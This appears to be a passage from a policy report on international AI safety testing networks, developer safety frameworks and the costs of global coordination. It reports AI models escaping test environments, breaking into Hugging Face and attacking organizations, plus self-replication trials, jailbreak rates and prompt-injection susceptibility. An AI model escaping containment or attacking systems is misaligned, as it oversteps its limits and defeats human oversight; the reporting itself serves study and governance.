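With downloaded weights, the institute can test in private, keep the same version for as long as it likes, and retrain the model to see what an attacker could do with it. But the download doesn't include the official service's filters. The institute also needs enough hardware. Holding a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at one byte each, takes all the memory of 20 H100 chips, and running it takes more. The weights also usually arrive after the developer has decided to release them, too late for a bad result to stop the release.

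Early access solves the timing problem because testers can use the model before release, sometimes with filters switched off, while the developer can still fix what they find. However, the developer usually chooses the testers and the terms, and may change the model after they finish. When US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they had only "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

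### A network without China

Since November 2024, government institutes that test AI have worked together in an international network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

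The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift in mandate toward the science of measurement as well as a change of name. The American member had already dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, its parent agency, calls it CAISSI in recent notices.

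The new name suits what the network had been doing. By then it had published three joint testing exercises, all of them mainly about how to test:

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one test | Math problems, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Institutes' scores on one test differed by up to 9.4 points |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Up to 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 85 and 74 percent of answers acceptable |
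| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Agents passed about 46 and 23 percent |
| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | English | 119 tasks | Choice of benchmark mattered most |

### Why the same test gave different scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same grade-school math problems. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to two settings: the limit on how much the model could write while working out a problem, and the way the marking software found the final answer in the text. A correct solution can count as wrong if the model runs out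 of room or the software checks the wrong part of the text. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

A second disagreement was not caused by a bug. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American institute's. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions. A user's result might range from the British score to the American one, depending on skill and care. In tests of dangerous abilities, the higher score is usually more useful, because a determined attacker will also keep improving the instructions.

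The hacking tests in the third exercise also had faults. The agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. Doubling the amount of text each agent could produce made almost no difference. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent, Model E, did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reverses the two models. The slip is small, but it shows why other institutes need the full report as well as the headline findings.

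### Do safeguards work in every language?

The second exercise was the network's most direct test of safeguards across languages. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers judged the models' answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably.

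On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on some kinds of harm, so a Kenyan user's choice of model could matter more than their choice of language.

The same weakness seems to help attackers in Asia. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a Singaporean exercise covering ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, in which attacks succeeded more often in regional languages than in English.

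Translation alone doesn't make a test valid in another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so helping was legal.

Grading is another problem. Institutes would like to use an AI model as the judge, but the one in the second exercise disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested listed some cautions and then explained what the test would need. The human grader rejected this answer, but the AI judge accepted it.

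AI judges did even worse when evaluating agents. The two judges in the third exercise disagreed with humans in about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average, and the errors were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The agents' low pass rates are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by carrying out a fraud, refusing a harmless task or being unable to work a tool. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out properly. With 156 tasks per language, chance could also move a pass rate by about 8 percentage points either way. The results are better evidence that agents are hard to test than that any language is especially unsafe. Singapore and South Korea have since run a narrower test, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), of how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting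 up a new employee.

### Who runs the tests?

An institute can belong to the network without being able to run an evaluation by itself. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of all three exercises to see what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material and graded answers, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted a bigger role.

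This affects the quality of the results. Kenyan graders were well placed to notice that the AI judges did badly in Kiswahili, but Singapore had designed the scoring system. No Indian institute supported the work in Hindi and Telugu.

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. Only two gave African researchers a high degree of independence: one by the Ugandan organization Sunbird AI, and a South African project on detecting sentiment in text. In both, the researchers controlled the design of the test and the resources to run it. Another project, IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources of computing power and model access. The study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link it finds between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition. Sunbird AI's project needed only about 20 hours on an advanced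 chip. For some tests, a modest grant that nobody can withdraw may do more for independence than a large credit from an AI company.

### How the United States tests Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models, beginning in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, the model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested the models for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

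In 2026 CAISI put more emphasis on how far Chinese models were behind. It treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities that best fit all the test results and puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was similar in ability to GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published tests implied a lag of about two months.

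Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public programming benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 74. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 78 and 44. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public benchmark in mind, or PortBench may measure something harder. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which rules out one kind of bias. But a single lag in months also depends on how much weight each subject gets, because DeepSeek's model was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

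The next report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favorable to a Chinese developer. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December and matched one from February in hacking. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on the model worked. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to help build an exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

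### How fair are the American tests?

The GLM-5.2 report compares the safeguards of complete American products with those of a bare model. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' outer filters on, as the public gets them, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai adds to its service. The report acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, as a criminal could, but it may be misleading for a customer of Z.ai's own app.

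In its capability tests, CAISI used American models with the outer filters off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but ordinary users can't get those versions. The American lead in hacking is therefore partly due to abilities that the companies don't offer to the public.

Critics of the 2025 report raised other objections. The essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* notes that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, back doors or data theft in the models. Winsome Marketing, an agency with no special standing in the field, fairly points out that outsiders can't repeat private tests and that deciding what counts as propaganda takes editorial judgment. Politics also weakens the report's credibility. When it came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".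 His department oversees CAISI and also promotes exports of American AI.

Another government's participation makes such results easier to trust. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on a test of building exploits, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI alone had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on the same benchmark. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it. The institutes tested it a week after launch, before Moonshot had released the weights, and could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

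CAISI's position is also insecure. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the center had lost two leaders since April, one after four days. He cited press reports that it had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and had been blocked from releasing model assessments. He also cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August. If that report is correct, institutes that test such models need secure facilities as well as chips. Khanna opposes the administration and was asking for explanations, so his letter doesn't establish what was blocked or who blocked it.

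### How China tests models

China introduced its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a network of existing organizations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than one government laboratory.

In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for many of the dangers Western institutes worry about, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for biology and chemistry. Those models are now several generations old.

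In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 made a working copy of itself in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90 percent. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools, so the trials tested whether the models could do it, not whether they would try without being told. The study is still a good example of testing across borders, since a Chinese team could run the same experiment on an American model and a Chinese one.

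They could do this because both models were open-weight. American institutes can download most of China's best models, but Chinese institutes can't download Claude or GPT-5.5, whose developers don't offer accounts in China. For now, American institutes can examine Chinese frontier models much more closely than Chinese institutes can examine American ones. That advantage depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. The restricted test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of what evaluators would lose if those developers stopped.

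China may also gain testing partners outside the network. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The promise was about AI in general, and joint testing is only one possible use for the new body.

### Who gets early access, and which models get missed?

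The clearest cases of early access in 2026 involve the United States and Britain, which both worked with Anthropic on Fable 5 before its launch. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used American closed models with their outer filters disabled, which normally requires the developer's help. The EU had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5, and the Fable order showed that even a close ally's access can depend on the US government. But the European Commission now has the power to evaluate models without relying on a developer's goodwill. None of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed one.

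National models tend to get less attention from official testers, who choose the most capable models. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its hacking tests because each was a candidate for the best open model at the time. The models named in the network's three exercises do not include Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus, Latin America's Latam-GPT or Abu Dhabi's K2 Think, and none of these four is the subject of the American evaluations. Others may still have tested them. A security company, for example, broke K2 Think's safeguards within hours of its release in 2025. But there seems to be no public register of who has tested what, so a ministry that wants to adopt a national model may have to search for evidence or rely on the developer's word.

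Models adapted from a base model need their own safety tests, because further training can change the base model's safeguards. AI Singapore warned that it had not aligned its May model, built on Qwen, for safety. That warning applies even if a dozen institutes have examined Qwen.

### What can institutes share?

Methods are the easiest thing to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), the programs used for most of the joint tests, are open source, so a Chinese or Indian institute could use them without joining the network. In 2026 the network also finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which addresses what went wrong in the first exercise. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings comparable, bring out a model's full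 ability and track down errors.

Institutes share results less fully. In the second exercise, they named Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but reported the scores only as "Model A" (85 percent acceptable answers) and "Model B" (74 percent). In the third, they didn't name the models. Anonymity may make it easier for developers and governments to cooperate, but it means that a school in Nairobi, for example, can't use the findings to pick the safer model.

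Some secrecy is unavoidable. Questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon could also help someone make one. Once a test is public, developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less informative. Canada's institute therefore recommends being open about methods but withholding dangerous test material and details of jailbreaks. As a result, other governments must trust the most important results without being able to check them. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2, for example, is private. It measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

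Two governments that distrust each other can partly get around this if the model is open. Each can download the same file, confirm that the copies match and test the model with its own secret questions. They can then compare conclusions. If American and Chinese testers both found that a model gave dangerous help with a virus, neither would need to see the other's questions to take the finding seriously.

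A closed model is harder to test, because the developer won't share the weights and the tester won't share the questions. One approach is to put both inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops this kind of technology. The developer and the tester would still have to agree on who builds the environment and how to check that the model inside it is the one the public will get.

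## Do safety commitments reach developers everywhere?

A safety evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides what happens next. Suppose a company finds, before release, that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company may have signed a pledge to control such risks and published a safety framework, a document explaining how it would do so. Neither guarantees that the company will hold the model back, or that anyone can force it to.

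### From Seoul to published frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, which organized the summit with South Korea, stressed that the signers included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine from the United States, two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, or TII), and one each from Canada, France and China. The sixteen did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any Indian company.

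Each signer promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Signers also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Ten of the twelve were original signers. A comparison with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that these ten were seven of the nine American signers, Canada's Cohere, G42 and Naver. Mistral, Samsung, TII and China's Zhipu AI had signed but were not among the twelve. Neither were the other two American signers, IBM and Inflection, though Inflection had lost most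 of its staff to Microsoft before it signed.

### What the frameworks promise

Most frameworks are built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". For biological weapons, they work roughly like this:

1. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic training serious help in making a weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability, often with an early warning level below the real threshold.
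3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger protections against misuse of the service and theft of the weights.
4. If the protections aren't ready, the company delays the release or pauses development.

Halting release or development is the step most likely to cost a company money, and not every company has promised to do it. Of twelve safety policies, METR found that nine named capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

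Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed how firm these promises are by scoring each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from fields like nuclear engineering, which have had decades to work out their methods. It may be fairer to compare them with the 54 percent that a company would score by copying the best practices found across the twelve frameworks.

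The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem than their scores. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and define the limit of acceptable risk with unmeasurable words like "severe". Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents contain, not how good the measures are or whether the companies carry them out.

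### Developers compared

The table covers leading developers and some national ones. "None known" means the developer is not among the twelve that have published a framework, though it may have internal rules.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Names dangerous thresholds | Tests before release | Explains when it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less firmly than before |
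| xAI (US) | Yes | As benchmark scores | Yes | Vaguely |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | None known | Under the EU code | None known |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Yes | None known | For content, by law | None known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (China) | No | None known | For content, by law | None known |
| G42 (UAE) | Yes | Biology and hacking | Yes | Yes |
| TII (UAE) | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
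| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | Broad risk levels | Yes | For release |
| Sarvam AI (India) | No | None known | None known | None known |

G42's framework is as specific as some American ones. If the company can't secure a model's weights well enough for the model's abilities, it must pause further development. Naver promised to test its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their capability grows sixfold, and to withhold a general-purpose system that needs more safeguards. Its framework sorts systems by purpose and overall risk, but doesn't specify, for example, how much help a system may give with a virus.

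This kind of framework covers only part of what people mean by safety. G42 helped launch K2 Think, the Emirati model whose safeguards a security company broke within hours. That didn't necessarily violate G42's framework, which applies its strictest rules only to models with dangerous abilities.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a safety pledge organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. A 2025 version added frontier risks. The pledge resembles the Seoul text in many ways, but it doesn't require companies to set risk thresholds or stop when a model crosses one.

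The closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework is a 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory has used it to sort models into zones, but no commercial developer has to follow it.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, may go further. By December 2025 it had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its founder, Jie Tang, also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Individual Signatories*), which asks governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. He signed as an individual, so his signature doesn't commit the company.

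### Have companies kept their promises?

Some companies have acted on their safety frameworks. In 2025 several announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for instance, added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was below the company's threshold for biological weapons.

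Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published details of the model's safety tests. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it made in Seoul.

Companies have also changed the promises themselves. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its protections if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

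Such changes can be reasonably defended, because a company that pauses alone loses customers and a competitor may create the same danger anyway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls this a coordination problem and proposes a way to make thresholds comparable across companies, so that auditors could check them. The paper says all frontier companies adopted the Seoul commitments, which is true only if DeepSeek and Alibaba are not considered frontier companies. If they are, American companies can cite them as a reason to keep their own promises flexible.

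### The EU code and who signed it

Governments have begun to turn these promises into legal duties. In California, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since a promise to "consider" pausing is hard to violate.

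The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding. If the developer of a model with systemic risk signs the safety chapter, it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

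Kroet (2025) counted 26 signers at the start of August 2025. An earlier list from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 28, and a later version of the page has 21. None of the eight signers no longer listed is a well-known model developer, so the shorter list doesn't mean major companies are leaving.

Neither list includes Meta or any developer from China, the Gulf, South Korea or India. Any of these companies that offers a systemic-risk model in Europe must find another way to show that it complies. The code can therefore reach companies that didn't sign it, but only if the Commission is willing to pursue them.

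### Can the EU enforce its rules on American developers?

The Commission's first test involves two companies that did sign. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, didn't name the recipients but told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).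 If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering. It can also order specific changes.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. As of December 6, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open in December or January.

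Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the act exempts research and testing on models that a company hasn't yet put on the market. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the act has a serious gap, because a model that escapes from a test can do damage in Europe before anyone there can buy it.

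The EU has so far shown that it can make American companies answer questions, but not that it can change how they run tests in California. Its power comes mostly from the European market, since a company that sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans will be reluctant to defy a regulator that can restrict its sales. A foreign developer that gives its model weights away and earns little in Europe has much less to lose, and a fine might be hard to collect if the company has no European office. Such a developer might also deny that European law applies to it, as DeepSeek did in an early reply to Italy's privacy regulator.

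### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signers: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil society groups. A list published the next day in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

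The United States didn't sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta are also absent. The company lists contain no Chinese, Gulf, Indian or South Korean developer, so the Paris Call covers fewer regions than the Seoul commitments did two years earlier.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support outside testing "where appropriate". They also promised to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, a sensible response to the summer's escapes. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. All signers agreed to publish evaluation results, except sensitive findings, in a standard format.

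The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and the text supports this, since it sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. Companies had promised in Seoul to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release, but in Paris they promised to be able to switch a model off without saying when they would do so.

### Why catastrophe is rarely the priority

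The memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment concludes that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on shared catastrophic threats. Officials in many middle powers and emerging economies see such threats as remote, or as less pressing than economic problems and access to the technology. For many of these countries, the visible risks are that AI will replace informal workers at home and lower the value of the work their people do for foreign companies.

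This ranking is easier to understand from the position of a country with no frontier developer. Its government can do little to keep a company in San Francisco from losing control of a model, but it can build a data center or negotiate a contract. The same priorities were evident at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Indian and foreign developers made two useful promises, neither of which concerns dangerous capabilities. They promised to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

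Rich countries don't always prioritize catastrophic risks from AI either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in 2026, including one on protecting children online, and that their other discussions of AI centered on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

The memo suggests that the United States guarantee other countries access to frontier models in exchange for safety commitments, but it also explains why this bargain may fail. Many governments don't trust American guarantees, especially after Washington blocked Fable, and the bargain works best for countries with something to offer in return, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A government that considers catastrophe remote may also sign the safety terms without putting much effort into meeting them.

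The ranking could change as dangerous models spread, and there are signs that it has begun to. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The memo predates the call. Counting how often national AI strategies mention catastrophic risks would be a better test of the memo's claim.

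### Do the gaps follow borders?

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices across countries. Its independent panel grades companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The December 2025 scores appear to show a national gap, with the five American companies averaging 1.87 and the three Chinese companies averaging 1.04.

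Nearly all of that gap comes from Anthropic (2.67), OpenAI (2.31) and Google DeepMind (2.08). The other two American companies, xAI and Meta, averaged 1.14, barely more than the Chinese companies. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave failing grades to three companies, xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Alibaba and Z.ai therefore did better than xAI. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

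The index may be somewhat unfair to Chinese companies because it gives credit for publishing safety information, and a Chinese developer may share more with its regulator than with the public. The grades also depend on the panel's judgment, so a difference of 0.1 means little.

Company size doesn't explain the pattern, because Alibaba and Meta are much larger than Anthropic. Capability explains some of it, since the three leaders also build many of the most capable models, and a framework about biological weapons matters less to a developer whose model can't help make them. But Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, when its best model was Claude 2. Today's best Chinese models are far more capable than Claude 2, and their developers haven't published anything similar.

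Incentives fit the evidence better. Anthropic's founders made safety the company's stated purpose, and it recruits staff and sells to businesses partly on that basis. G42 needed American chips and had taken a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft that came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, so it had a strong reason to show it could be trusted. TII, also in the UAE, signed the same pledge in Seoul but isn't on METR's list. Chinese law gives developers much stronger reasons to test for forbidden political content than for help with weapons.

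National borders still matter because governments create many of these incentives. But there is little evidence on national developers because the index doesn't grade any company from the Gulf, India or South Korea. The contrast between G42 and TII is a single case, but it suggests that a chip supplier or a large investor can sometimes persuade a developer to publish a framework when a summit pledge hasn't led it to do so.

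## Does fragmentation make global coordination costlier?

Governments have to agree with one another to bind every frontier developer, whereas an investor or a chip supplier can put pressure on one developer at a time. Sovereign AI could make agreement harder to reach by increasing the number of governments whose consent matters.

### Four costs of an agreement

Suppose several governments want a rule requiring anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. They would have to agree on the terms, check that everyone complies, respond if someone doesn't, and decide where to negotiate.

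Agreement gets harder to reach as more governments join, because each has its own interests and may be able to block the text. If each government had a 90 percent chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be 81 percent with two governments and 35 percent with ten. In practice governments often follow their allies, so the chance probably wouldn't fall this fast.

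The work of checking compliance depends on the number of developers as well as the number of governments. A new American developer is one more company to inspect, but it doesn't add a party to the negotiations, because the US government can bind it by law. When a country gets its first frontier developer, its government also has to be persuaded.

Punishing a breach also gets harder as more governments join a deal. If two governments have a deal, each can respond to the other's breach by ceasing to comply. Among ten governments, the same response would also hurt eight that did nothing wrong. One government could instead stop selling chips to the offender, but it would lose the sales while all the others benefited, so each has a reason to leave the penalty to someone else. Sovereign AI weakens this penalty further by making countries harder to cut off. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology,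 and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment note that sovereignty may deter others from cutting a country off.

The last difficulty is choosing a forum, which matters because the forum determines who gets a vote. A government that expects to lose in one forum can push for another, which delays negotiations on AI until governments agree on where to hold them.

### Why ten countries don't need 45 deals

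If every government made a separate deal with every other, the number of deals among n governments would be

n(n − 1) / 2

Each of the n governments has n − 1 possible partners, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Two governments need one deal, and ten need 45. Inspections grow even faster if each government insists on checking all the others itself. A shared body, or hub, avoids most of this work:

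| | Two states | Ten states, separate deals | Ten states, one shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 1 | 45 | 1 text with 10 signatures |
| Inspection arrangements | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| Response to a breach | The other state | Up to nine states, each on its own | Joint, if members can agree |

The number of parties still matters when countries negotiate through a central forum. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks under the GATT. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38 percent among 125 parties. In this common forum, the number of parties grew almost sevenfold and the negotiating time elevenfold, far less than the 45-fold increase in possible pairs of parties. However, two rounds are weak evidence, and the later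 one also covered services and intellectual property.

Another way to avoid the 45 deals is to leave most countries out. By CSET's estimate, the United States and China together have 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a single deal between them could cover most frontier training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a similar arrangement. A coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until superintelligence could be developed safely, while people kept access to today's safe applications.

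Most sovereign AI projects wouldn't add a party to such a deal, because national models are usually far too small to fall under its limit. A country like Singapore would matter more as a host, because a Chinese or American company might rent a data center there to escape the limit. A deal about how people use models would need many more countries to sign, since anyone can run an open-weight model.

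### For and against a central institution

Cihon and colleagues use environmental, trade and other agreements to assess whether AI needs one central institution. By "fragmentation" they mean a patchwork of international bodies with different members and rules, which can exist even when the technology is shared. Of their six criteria, two favor a central body, two count against it, and the results on the other two depend on its design.

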